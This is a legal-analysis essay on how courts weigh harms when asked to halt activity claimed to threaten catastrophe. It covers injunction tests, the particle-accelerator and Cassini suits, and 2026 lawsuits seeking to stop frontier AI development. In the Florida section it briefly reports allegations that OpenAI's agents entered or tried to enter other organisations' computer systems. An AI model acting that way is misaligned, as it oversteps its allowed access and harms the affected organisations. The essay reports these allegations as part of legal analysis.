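# Preliminary injunctions against claimed catastrophe: how courts weigh harms when asked to halt AI development, and what standard they should use

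## What a judge decides before trial, and the tests that apply

A preliminary injunction, which Florida calls a temporary injunction, is a court order that forbids or requires conduct until the court decides the case. A plaintiff asks for one when the harm would happen before trial, for example when a former employee is about to hand over trade secrets or a crew is about to fell a forest. Judges have long experience with requests like these, but much less with claims that the defendant's activity could kill everyone on Earth. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, made that claim in 2008. Plaintiffs made it again in 2026 in suits against companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

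A judge usually decides such a motion by comparing the harm that refusing the order would do to the plaintiff with the harm that granting it would do to the defendant. Lawyers call this comparison the balance of hardships, and the judge considers it together with a rough forecast of who will win at trial. Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, a law-review article on the collider, argued that this analysis starts to break down when one of the harms is the end of the world.

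### Deciding early, on little evidence

A case can take years to reach trial, partly because each side first collects documents and testimony from the other, a stage called discovery. A judge who hears a motion for a preliminary injunction has little of that material and relies mostly on affidavits, which are written statements under oath. According to Johnson, the hearing can take place as soon as ten days after the defendant gets notice, and any injunction lasts until the trial is over.

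A judge who rules before trial can err in two ways. She may halt conduct that later proves lawful, or let it continue and learn at trial that it was unlawful, when the damage can't be repaired. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, Chief Justice Rose Bird (1983) wrote for California's highest court that the goal of any test for preliminary injunctions is "to minimize the harm which an erroneous interim decision may cause".

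Bird's own case illustrates the harm the first error can do. In August 1981, Imperial County won an order limiting a company's hazardous-waste site to geothermal and pesticide wastes. About two thirds of the waste the site had taken in over one two-month period fell outside those categories. More than two years after the parties sued each other, there had still been no trial, and Bird urged the lower court to schedule one. Had the company gone on to win, it would have lost that business for the whole time because the county had seemed likely to win.

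The second error happened in Montana in August 2009, when a federal trial judge refused to stop the Forest Service from selling fire-damaged timber across 1,652 acres of national forest. Loggers started work a week later and had done about 49 percent of the planned cutting when winter stopped them. In June 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ordered the injunction, too late to save the trees already cut. Judge William Fletcher later explained the court's reasons in *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011).

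Money can often compensate a defendant for a wrongful halt. *Florida Rule of Civil Procedure 1.610*, in the text effective from October 2026, normally requires a plaintiff to post a bond to cover the defendant's costs and damages if the order proves wrongful. The rule makes an exception for an order issued solely to prevent physical injury to a person, and a plaintiff who says that a machine will kill people would presumably invoke it. If a court wrongly refuses to order a halt, a later award of money may not be able to repair the harm. Courts call such harm irreparable, and a plaintiff usually has to show it to get an injunction.

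### The federal test and the sliding scale

The current federal wording comes from a dispute over sonar. Environmental groups sued the Navy over training exercises off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals, and the lower courts restricted the Navy's use of sonar there. The Supreme Court of the United States, in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), lifted the two restrictions that the Navy had challenged. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a plaintiff must establish four things:

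- that he is "likely to succeed on the merits", meaning on the legal claim itself;
- that irreparable harm is likely, and more than a "possibility", unless the judge acts before trial;
- that the "balance of equities", another name for the balance of hardships, "tips in his favor";
- that the order would be in the public interest, which brings in effects on people who are not parties to the case.

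The Court decided the case on the last two factors. Even if the plaintiffs had proved irreparable injury, Roberts wrote, harm to an unknown number of animals weighed less than the danger of deploying a poorly trained antisubmarine force. The Court never decided whether the plaintiffs had a good claim.

Roberts also left open whether the four parts are separate hurdles or weights that can offset one another. The Fourth Circuit treated them as hurdles. The Second and Seventh Circuits kept a sliding scale, in which a stronger showing of harm can make up for a weaker legal claim. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit wrote that "the more net harm an injunction can prevent", the weaker the claim can be. Fletcher also accepted a sliding scale in the Montana case. He held that a plaintiff who raises only "serious questions going to the merits" can still get the order if the balance of hardships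 tips sharply toward the plaintiff, and if the plaintiff also shows likely irreparable harm and a public interest in the order. He treated earlier Ninth Circuit decisions that had skipped those last two requirements as superseded.

The balance was lopsided. People who hiked and hunted on 1,652 acres stood to lose the use of them, while the government risked losing up to $16,000 in revenue, or $70,000 if a delayed sale drew no bids. Fletcher doubted the larger figure and, in the part of the opinion on the legal claim, discounted it: if delay created a 10 percent risk of no bids, the loss was worth $7,000. He was explicitly multiplying a harm by its probability, though the stakes were too small for anyone to object. He also weighed 18 to 26 temporary jobs under the public interest factor and found them insufficient.

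Judge Michael Mosman, a trial judge who sat with the panel, agreed and explained why the flexibility should apply to the merits. At this stage, he wrote, a judge can predict harm far better than she can predict the winner. Both parties accepted that loggers would cut more than 1,600 acres if the court did nothing. But they could not yet argue the claim properly, because the schedule was short and they were "often mostly guessing" about the facts behind it. Mosman's reasoning is persuasive in a logging case, but it depends on the parties roughly agreeing about what will happen if the court refuses the injunction. In a suit over a feared catastrophe, they disagree about that.

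The Supreme Court returned to the subject in 2024, in *Starbucks Corp. v. McKinney*. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on union organising, may ask a court for an injunction while its own proceedings run, and the statute lets the judge grant whatever relief is "just and proper". The Sixth Circuit had applied an easier test to the Board's requests. On 13 June the justices rejected that approach and required the traditional four factors, as SCOTUSblog's case page records. According to its analysis of the opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas began from a strong presumption that judges with power to grant injunctions will follow traditional principles. A plaintiff who sues under a federal statute therefore cannot rely on general wording about relief to get an easier test.

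Courts in the western states continued to use the sliding scale after the decision. In a March 2026 memorandum, the Ninth Circuit (2026) set out the four-part test with "serious questions" as an alternative way to satisfy its first part. In a May memorandum, the Ninth Circuit (2026) applied the scale again and noted that a judge who finds no likelihood of success may deny the motion without considering the other factors.

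### California and Florida

The main suits against AI developers are in the state courts of California and Florida, and neither state uses the federal wording.

California judges weigh two interrelated factors. As Bird stated them, the first is the likelihood that the plaintiff will prevail at trial, and the second is the interim harm to the plaintiff from a refusal compared with the harm to the defendant from an order. Neither factor has a fixed weight, so a plaintiff with a fairly clear case may get the order even though the comparison of harms goes against him, and a very heavy harm to the defendant can defeat a plaintiff who will probably win. A later decision of the Supreme Court of California kept both factors and described the first as a "reasonable probability" of success. California judges count harm to the public within the comparison of harms, not as a separate factor. The plaintiff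 must also ordinarily present evidence of irreparable injury or interim harm, according to the California Court of Appeal (2015), which quoted a 2003 decision of the state's highest court.

Bird added a rule for government plaintiffs, which would matter if a county or an attorney general sued an AI company. If an ordinance itself provides for injunctions, and the government shows a reasonable probability that the defendant broke it, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The judge compares the actual harms only if the defendant shows that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. The waste company failed to show this, because it would lose substantial revenue but could still handle the wastes that its permit allowed.

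Florida's wording is stricter. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's decision in *Florida Department of Health v. Florigrown, LLC* (2021), a dispute over medical marijuana licences, the party seeking an injunction must show that it has a "substantial likelihood of success on the merits", that it lacks an adequate remedy at law (usually because damages would not be enough), that it will suffer irreparable harm if the judge refuses, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. The motion fails if any one of these is missing. The Florida District Court of Appeal (2025) repeated the list in slightly different words and required "competent substantial evidence" for each element.

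That list omits the balance of hardships, so as written, the test does not let a Florida plaintiff make up for a weak claim by showing an enormous harm. Judges may apply the test more loosely than its wording suggests. In *Equal Ground Education Fund, Inc. v. Secretary, Florida Department of State* (2026), a redistricting case in the Supreme Court of Florida, Justice Tanenbaum wrote a concurrence, which no other justice signed, saying the trial judge had weighed the consequences of both granting and denying the order. In Tanenbaum's view, a temporary injunction exists to keep things as they are until the court can give full relief, and the judge makes only a "threshold, cursory prediction" of who will win.

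It can be hard to say what preserving the status quo requires. In the marijuana case, the trial judge at first refused the order because it would have changed the status quo by halting a licensing process already under way. An AI developer in the middle of a training run could make the same argument.

### A theatre due for demolition

Johnson lists planned demolitions of historic buildings among the ordinary occasions for these motions. Suppose a developer plans to demolish an 1890s theatre on Monday. A preservation society sues, arguing that the city issued the permit without the review its own heritage ordinance requires. Within a week the judge has the permit file, an architect's affidavit that nobody could rebuild the interior, and loan papers showing that delay costs the developer $40,000 a month. Trial is nine months away, so a wrongful halt would cost the developer $360,000. A wrongful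 refusal would let the developer destroy the theatre. No payment would bring it back, but people can still roughly estimate its value, and the evidence supports a figure of $3 million. The judge thinks the society has a 40 percent chance of winning.

She can now multiply each error by the chance that she commits it:

- Refusing risks 0.4 × $3,000,000 = $1,200,000.
- Granting risks 0.6 × $360,000 = $216,000.

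Granting the injunction risks less money than refusing it, as long as the society's chance of winning is above about 11 percent. If the building were a plain warehouse worth $300,000 to the town, refusing would risk only $120,000, less than granting would, so the judge should let the demolition go ahead. If the theatre were worth $6 million, the threshold would drop to about 6 percent. The lawyers can argue about how much such changes in the facts should affect the decision.

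The legal tests would give different results for a plaintiff with a 40 percent chance of success. A federal judge who requires the plaintiff to satisfy each of the four parts would refuse the order, if "likely" means better than even. The Ninth Circuit's sliding scale and California's two-factor test would probably allow it. A Florida judge would probably refuse it because the plaintiff lacks a substantial likelihood of success.

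The arithmetic is usable because both losses are limited and a week was long enough to gather evidence on each. Nobody doubts, also, that the theatre will fall if the judge refuses an injunction, or that her order would keep it standing.

### Unbounded and unfalsifiable claims

A claim of catastrophe can lack those features in two separate ways. The harm may be unbounded, meaning that the claimed loss has no stated upper limit. Human extinction is unbounded if the plaintiff counts all the future generations who would never live. If he counts only the people now alive, the loss is vast but limited. The claim may also be unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence obtainable before the feared event could refute it.

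An unlimited alleged loss and a claim that nobody can refute in advance can each occur without the other. Suppose a plaintiff sues to stop a space agency from nudging an asteroid because he believes the push will send it into the Earth. His alleged loss has no limit if future generations are counted, but astronomers can calculate the new orbit and prove him wrong before launch. Now suppose neighbours claim that drilling on a building site will ruin a painting in a sealed tomb below. If no instrument can image the inside and opening the tomb would destroy the painting, nobody can refute them in advance, even though the most anyone stands to lose is one painting.

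The collider's opponents were accused of making a claim with both features. Johnson pointed out that only the destruction of the planet could confirm their theories, and that years of safe running would not prove the next run safe. He concluded that falsifiability is "illusory" where the disaster is the only test. That is right about direct tests, but it may not hold for indirect evidence. A theory that predicts a disaster usually predicts other things too, and some of those may be observable now. Physicists answered the black-hole theory partly by pointing to dense stars that have survived bombardment by cosmic rays. On the first day of the hearing, a judge can ask the plaintiff's expert what observation, short of the catastrophe, would change their mind.

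The two features cause problems in different parts of the test. A loss without a limit distorts the comparison of harms. A claim that nobody can check leaves the judge without a sound basis for the earlier findings that the harm is likely and the legal claim is good. Better evidence might solve the second problem but not the first.

A judge who hears a motion to halt frontier AI development has as little time as the judge in the theatre case and risks the same two errors. She must weigh the cost of delay to a company, which is high but measurable, against the end of humanity, whose probability experts dispute and perhaps no one can measure before trial. Can comparing these harms still help her decide, or does the size of the claimed harm settle every such motion in advance? If it does, what standard should she use instead?

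## How courts handled the collider and plutonium-launch cases

The size of the claimed harm has not determined the outcome of any case decided so far. Between 1997 and 2010, plaintiffs asked courts in the United States and Europe to stop a spacecraft carrying plutonium and two particle accelerators that they believed could destroy the Earth. They lost every time, usually on grounds that did not require the judge to compare the harms.

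### The Cassini launch

NASA planned to launch Cassini, a Saturn probe powered by 72.3 pounds of plutonium-238, on 13 October 1997. Six days before the launch date, the Hawaii County Green Party and a Florida peace group asked a federal judge in Hawaii to postpone it. They feared that the rocket would fail on the way up, or that the probe would hit the atmosphere in August 1999, when it was due to swing past the Earth to gain speed. The possible harm was terrible but limited. A probe that burned up on re-entry could kill thousands of people and perhaps millions, as Johnson wrote in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016).

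The groups had few laws to choose from. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and under the statute that allows negligence claims against it, plaintiffs can recover only money, after the damage is done. The groups relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act, or NEPA, which requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it. NEPA does not forbid dangerous projects, so a plaintiff has to show that the study was inadequate, and the remedy is a better study.

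In *Hawaii County Green Party v. Clinton* (1997), Judge David Ezra of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii refused to halt the Cassini launch. He applied the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale, as it stood before *Winter*, and found that the groups had not shown they were likely to win. NASA had taken the "hard look" at accidents, health risks and solar power that NEPA required, while the groups' declarations dealt largely with plutonium in general and with other missions. The groups also argued that nobody should trust NASA's estimates for Cassini because it had grossly underestimated the chance of the Challenger disaster. Ezra gave little weight to evidence about earlier projects. That was probably right under NEPA, where a judge only checks that the agency considered what it had to consider. But a judge who needs to know how likely an accident is should give considerable weight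 to how accurate the defendant's past estimates were.

Ezra also criticised the groups' timing. NASA had made its final decision by mid-August, but the groups had chosen to wait for the President's approval. He would not let that choice delay the launch "in the eleventh hour".

Both sides argued about the harms. The government called the feared accident "the most remote possibility" and said a delay would certainly hurt a mission that had cost the United States about $3.3 billion. One of its lawyers told the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (1997) that 16 European nations were taking part. Defendants in such cases can nearly always draw this contrast, because a halt is certain to harm them and the catastrophe may not happen.

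### Wagner's suits over the Long Island accelerator

Walter Wagner sued three times over particle accelerators. The first two suits, filed in California in May 1999 and in New York in March 2000, concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island.

Wagner had also written to *Scientific American* about the danger of black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied in the magazine that RHIC would not make black holes but might make strangelets, tiny lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. Under the most pessimistic theory, a strangelet would convert everything around it until the Earth was a dense ball about a hundred metres across. Wilczek thought such a disaster "not plausible", but the press reported the story.

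Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger. They found "no credible mechanisms for catastrophic scenarios at RHIC", according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999). The New York court dismissed Wagner's case in May 2000, and the California court dismissed the other in June 2001, when the machine was already running.

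A lawyer could have questioned the physicists on several points. Three theorists at CERN, the European laboratory then planning the Large Hadron Collider, had concluded that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that a Cambridge physicist later showed that both their paper and the Brookhaven review contained conceptual errors in the mathematics that understated the risk. In his later article, Johnson adds that one risk model put the chance of making a dangerous strangelet at no more than one in 10,000, which the reviewers considered "a comfortable margin of error". They later changed the figure to one in 100,000. Both figures are upper bounds, and the true chance may well have been zero, but federal regulators often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

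### *Sancho v. Department of Energy*

In March 2008 Wagner and Luis Sancho, acting without a lawyer, sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider before it started. They claimed it might destroy the Earth by creating a strangelet, a microscopic black hole, or a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a single magnetic pole that would set off a runaway reaction. They named CERN and the American agencies that had helped pay for the machine as defendants. Their legal argument again depended on NEPA, because the agencies had not prepared an environmental impact statement.

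In September 2008, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* for lack of jurisdiction. NEPA applies only to a "major Federal action", so she considered how much the United States had contributed to the collider and how much control it had. It had contributed $531 million towards a construction cost of $5.84 billion, or about 9 percent, and an earlier court had found 10 percent too little. The United States had also agreed to help build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets, but had no vote on CERN's council. Gillmor acknowledged that scientists disagreed and that the matter concerned more than just physicists, but wrote that "Congress did not enact NEPA for the purpose of allowing this debate" in a federal court.

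This reasoning did not depend on the harm alleged, so a 9 percent share would have been too small whether the plaintiffs feared a chemical spill or the end of the world. Johnson points out that even if they had won, NEPA would have required only a pause while officials wrote the statement.

Wagner appealed, and in August 2010 three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal for a different reason in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). They held that he lacked standing, the right to bring the case. A plaintiff has standing if he faces an injury, the defendant's conduct causes it, and a ruling in his favour would probably remedy it. The judges wrote that an injury requires a "credible threat of harm", and that Wagner had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences", which they considered a "speculative fear of future harm" and therefore not enough. Even if it had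 been enough, no ruling could have affected the collider, because the United States did not control it and nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit. A group of physicists had similarly argued, in a brief filed by the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), that the project would continue even if the United States withdrew its share.

The point about control is hard to fault, but the judges gave much less support for their remarks about speculation. They wrote only a few sentences, discussed no physics, and did not explain how to tell a speculative threat from a credible one. Lawyers call a threat speculative when its probability is low, but also when the evidence is poor or the plaintiff's story makes no sense. An incoherent story is probably a good reason to ignore an enormous harm, but a low probability might not be.

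### CERN's immunity and the Strasbourg application

European opponents lived closer to the collider but could not easily sue its operator, CERN. It is an intergovernmental organisation, and its treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from legal process in both countries. A Swiss court dismissed a 2008 suit for that reason, according to Johnson. The treaties also require CERN to offer a way to settle private disputes, such as arbitration. Johnson found no sign that any opponent had asked for arbitration, and he doubted that it would help, because CERN controls its form. He thought that CERN had no immunity in American courts and that a plaintiff could have sued it in Illinois, where a federal laboratory was to handle about an eighth of the collider's data.

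Some opponents sued CERN's member states instead. One took Austria to the European Court of Human Rights and asked for interim measures, the court's nearest equivalent to a preliminary injunction. In August 2008 the court refused in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

### The German order of February 2010

A German woman living in Zurich received a much fuller answer when she asked the courts to make Germany use its position in CERN to limit the collider to the energies of older accelerators, at least until someone had empirically refuted the warnings about black holes. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. The administrative courts refused her interim relief, and on 18 February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

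Much of the reasoning favours people who fear catastrophes. Germany's constitution protects life and health, and the judges read it as obliging the state to guard them against dangers from others. The greater the possible harm, they wrote, the lower the probability at which the state must act. An event of apocalyptic scale must be practically excluded, as far as science and technology can tell. If there is a comprehensible way for such an event to happen, and scientists either discuss it or cannot fully exclude it, the state must take precautions and must not take part in the risky activity itself.

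The judges also let her challenge the refusal of interim relief without waiting for a full trial. A final judgment was unlikely before the collider reached the energy she feared, and by then, if she was right, she would have lost her rights for good.

The applicant first had to show that a danger existed by giving a coherent account of how the experiment could cause the harm. The judges said that even the destruction of the Earth does not excuse an applicant from this requirement. Otherwise, officials could not tell warnings that deserve investigation from idle prophecies, and anyone could stop any research project by inventing a warning to fit it. An applicant cannot meet the requirement by demanding that the state refute the warning.

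They were fairly specific about what a coherent account requires in an advanced science. The applicant

- cannot rely on a general distrust of the laws of physics;
- has to deal with the evidence and arguments against her;
- cannot support her theory with ideas that contradict well-tested knowledge in the field;
- cannot make up a causal chain for the occasion that nobody could check independently.

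Her complaint failed on these points. She said that some of her supporting ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", were unpublished and not worked out even in outline. The court found no "coherent account" of how the disaster she feared would happen, in the English wording of the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010).

The court therefore required a plaintiff to describe a causal mechanism that others can examine before the severity of the harm could lower the probability she must show. This seems a sensible way to handle claims that nobody can refute, because the judge does not have to assign a probability to a story that makes no sense. The test also depends heavily on the word "coherent", and the judges gave themselves little room to decide independently what qualified. They held that the government should weigh scientific disputes and that courts only check whether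 it did so properly. The government had relied on the majority of physicists, who thought the danger was ruled out. The judges noted that even the minority claimed only that nobody had disproved their models.

The same test could produce a different result where scientists are seriously divided. If respected scientists published a mechanism for catastrophe and their colleagues could not exclude it, the applicant would satisfy the causal requirement, and the state would then have to meet the demanding standard of practical exclusion. The judges also distinguished earlier cases about nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity kills and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it.

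### The safety evidence no judge tested

Johnson found in 2009 that no lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider had produced a ruling on its safety. Gillmor had CERN's safety report, attached to a government affidavit, but never had to decide whether the report was right.

CERN's 2003 safety study had relied on the theory that microscopic black holes evaporate almost at once. The physicist William Unruh then questioned how other physicists had derived this result, although he still considered the effect "almost certainly right". CERN needed an argument that would hold even if such black holes were stable.

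One argument that the collider is safe relies on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have hit the Earth throughout its history and cause collisions like the collider's. KIT, a German research university, estimates that matching the collisions nature has produced on Earth over several billion years would take about a million Large Hadron Collider experiments. The Earth has survived those collisions, so they look harmless.

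This argument has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a particle that is nearly at rest, so any black hole it made would keep moving at great speed and could pass straight through the Earth. In the collider, two protons meet almost head-on and their momentum largely cancels, which means that a black hole might stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano tried to close the gap in 2008. Johnson describes their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

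1. Assume that the collider makes black holes and that they do not evaporate. How fast they grow depends on how many dimensions space and time have. With seven dimensions, the Earth would last at least six billion years, about as long as the Sun is likely to spare it. With five, they could guarantee only 300,000 years, which they did not find comforting.
2. Look for objects dense enough to stop a fast black hole made by a cosmic ray. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields may slow the incoming cosmic rays until the collisions are weaker than the collider's.
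3. Some white dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, avoid this problem. Giddings and Mangano found eight with suitable masses, magnetic fields and ages.
4. If such black holes were dangerous, they would have destroyed these white dwarfs by now, and astronomers can still see them.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety report, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), drew on their work and also found no risk. Its summary used the stronger phrase "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then announced that the report excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. Johnson objected that the claims grew stronger at each step although the evidence had not changed. He also had reason to worry about the report's independence, because its five authors all worked in CERN's theory division.

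The critics' arguments varied in quality. Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, calculated that the world might end slightly more than five years after the first full-energy collisions. Two journals rejected his paper, and Hermann Nicolai of a Max Planck institute called the argument invalid and internally inconsistent. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga was harder to dismiss. He claimed that Giddings and Mangano had left "a residual catastrophic risk", though he did not predict a disaster. He argued that under a different model, black holes might grow quickly and release energy equal to 12 megatons of TNT every second. He also argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through white dwarfs, in which case the survival of the eight stars would be weak evidence of safety.

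Giddings and Mangano disputed the alternative model within three weeks. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had developed it, later wrote with a colleague that they too saw no catastrophic danger. But when Johnson wrote, CERN had not answered the argument about smaller black holes. Plaga proposed raising the collider's energy in steps instead of shutting it down completely. This would burden a defendant much less than a complete halt.

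If a judge had heard all this, the collider's defenders would probably have won, since they had a detailed argument that astronomers could check and the best critic claimed only that the argument had a gap. But a hearing might still have been useful, because the defenders had answered one argument and not another, and a judge could have noticed that without understanding quantum gravity.

A later German court came closer to the merits. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports a ruling in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia that relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 safety reports. The state's justice ministry said that, given scientific knowledge at the time, a hazard from the collider was "impossible". That is a conclusion about safety, but it rests on reports from CERN, which runs the collider.

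### Three doctrines under strain

Johnson suspected that most judges would dismiss a case like this on procedural grounds if they plausibly could. He argued that any judge who did not would have trouble with three bodies of doctrine, including the preliminary injunction test and cost-benefit analysis. The injunction test is hard to apply because the harm remains overwhelming even when heavily discounted for improbability, and small changes in the inputs to a cost-benefit analysis produce wildly different answers.

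Third, under the rules on expert testimony, American federal judges screen scientific witnesses by asking, among other things, whether a theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field generally accepts it. The general acceptance test would strongly favour CERN. Johnson replied that general acceptance means almost nothing here, because the plaintiffs' complaint is that physicists have misjudged the risk of their own experiment. He added that experts who side with CERN may fear for their careers and those on the other side for their lives.

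He is right that a field's consensus is weaker evidence when its scientists want the experiment to go ahead, but he goes too far in giving that consensus almost no weight. Parts of a safety argument can be sound even if the scientists making it have an interest in the result. The magnetic field of a white dwarf, for example, does not depend on who funds the astronomer. He proposed that judges still evaluate such cases by examining how the scientists reached their assessment.

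### What the cases are precedent for

Lawyers on both sides of an AI suit will be tempted to cite these rulings for more than they decided. Ezra's ruling concerns the review of an agency's environmental study, and as a trial court decision, it does not bind other judges. Gillmor's ruling would matter if someone sued a federal agency for helping to fund an AI project, because she decided when minority federal funding makes a project federal. She did not find that the collider was safe or that the plaintiffs' fears were foolish.

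Defendants will probably cite the "speculative fear" passage most, but the Ninth Circuit marked that decision as unfit for publication and, with narrow exceptions, not precedent. A defendant would therefore do better to cite the published cases the judges relied on. The European rulings do not bind American courts. A judge could still borrow the German court's reasoning about what a state owes its citizens, but that court did not decide what a private company owes its neighbours, and it left open whether the state's duty covers dangers from an international organisation.

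None of these courts held that a judge lacks the power to halt an activity because it might end humanity, or that a tiny chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt. The plaintiffs' worst practical problem in *Sancho* was that they had sued a minor contributor, while the operator was beyond the court's reach. A plaintiff who sues the company that trains an AI model avoids most of that problem, but must still convince the court that the threat is credible and that the company has broken or is about to break a law.

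## The lawsuits over AI development, and whether a court can reach the weighing

Two pending suits ask state judges to stop AI companies from building stronger models. Florida's attorney general filed one in June 2026, and four advocacy groups filed the other in November. Before comparing harms, each judge has to decide whether the plaintiff may sue and whether the company has probably broken a law. Most of the arguments on those points have little to do with how dangerous AI is.

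### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued five OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in the circuit court of Highlands County on 1 June. The case is mainly about ChatGPT as people already use it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled families about the chatbot's safety, collected children's data without their parents' consent, and released a product that has encouraged suicide and violence. The ten counts include claims under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms the public's health or safety.

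In its count on defective design, Florida alleges that the defendants themselves believe ChatGPT could cause "the extinction of humanity", then turns to dangers it considers more immediate, such as advice on self-harm. In June, Florida requested final orders covering children's data, misleading statements about risk, and the other practices it considers unlawful, along with damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It did not ask the court to stop new models.

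The parties spent the summer arguing about which court should hear the case. OpenAI moved it to federal court because Florida had cited a federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). On 10 July, Florida asked the federal court to send the case back, arguing that it had sued only under state law (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). The federal judge found no jurisdiction and returned the case to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 10 September 2026).

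On 28 September, nearly four months after suing, Florida moved for a temporary injunction. It asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails, as Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reported. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* describes these as third-party guardrails and adds that the order would bind Altman too. Florida also wants the judge to:

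- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT;
- stop OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards;
- stop the company from misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is;
- restrict the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and its habit of prolonging conversations.

Florida supported its main request with incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had entered or tried to enter other organisations' computer systems. It also cited the company's public support for slowing down. OpenAI replied publicly that it would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). That is a sensible argument to make to a legislature, but a defendant can rarely escape liability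 by arguing that its competitors do the same thing.

OpenAI could also answer that it had already stopped. Shortly before Florida filed the motion, the company announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Judges are often wary of this argument, because a company that stops voluntarily can start again. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to the account of the pause it gave in November.

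As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no written opposition from OpenAI, no hearing and no ruling on the motion.

### The San Francisco suit

Private plaintiffs had also challenged AI development in court. Tamlyn Hunt sued OpenAI in Hawaii in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The largest private suit came on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

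The claimed risk of catastrophe is central to this case. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups argue that the companies do not understand their own systems and cannot reliably control them, and that AI will soon begin improving itself without human help. Much of their evidence for the danger is statements by the companies' own executives.

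The groups want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The order they seek would bar models more capable than those that existed on the day they sued, as well as research by AI systems into stronger AI. The companies could presumably keep selling what they already sell.

So far the groups appear to be seeking only a final injunction, which a judge grants after deciding the case. In California, a plaintiff who wants an order before trial must normally file a separate application with evidence, and the groups appear not to have filed one by early December. Until they do, the San Francisco judge has no reason to weigh the harms of a halt before trial against the harms of refusing one.

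The plaintiffs may have good reasons to wait before seeking a preliminary injunction. A judge who refused one might also comment on how weak the claim looked, and the companies would quote those comments for years. But waiting also weakens their request, because plaintiffs who say the world may end soon will have to explain why they waited several months. In the Cassini case, Judge Ezra held a much shorter delay against the people who wanted to stop the launch.

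### Two suits that pull the other way

Other plaintiffs have gone to court because they object to AI companies slowing down or restricting access. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in the federal court for northern California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law, which forbids rivals to restrict competition by agreement, by agreeing to slow development. They say most of the agreement took shape on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive published an essay calling for a slowdown and three of his rivals publicly agreed. The plaintiffs want to represent all paid subscribers in the country, who they say would get less for their money.

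The companies' best answer is probably that four people expressing similar opinions on the same day did not make a binding deal. The case could still affect the other suits. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, so OpenAI could consent to Florida's order without agreeing to anything with its competitors. If all five defendants in San Francisco consented to the same halt, the subscribers might argue that this was the forbidden agreement in another form. A halt that a judge imposed after a contested hearing would be much harder to attack on that ground.

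The second suit concerns access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer the same day. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada and lost its access. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had sued the government. According to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026), it filed the case on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Anthropic is not a party, and the outcome is unclear.

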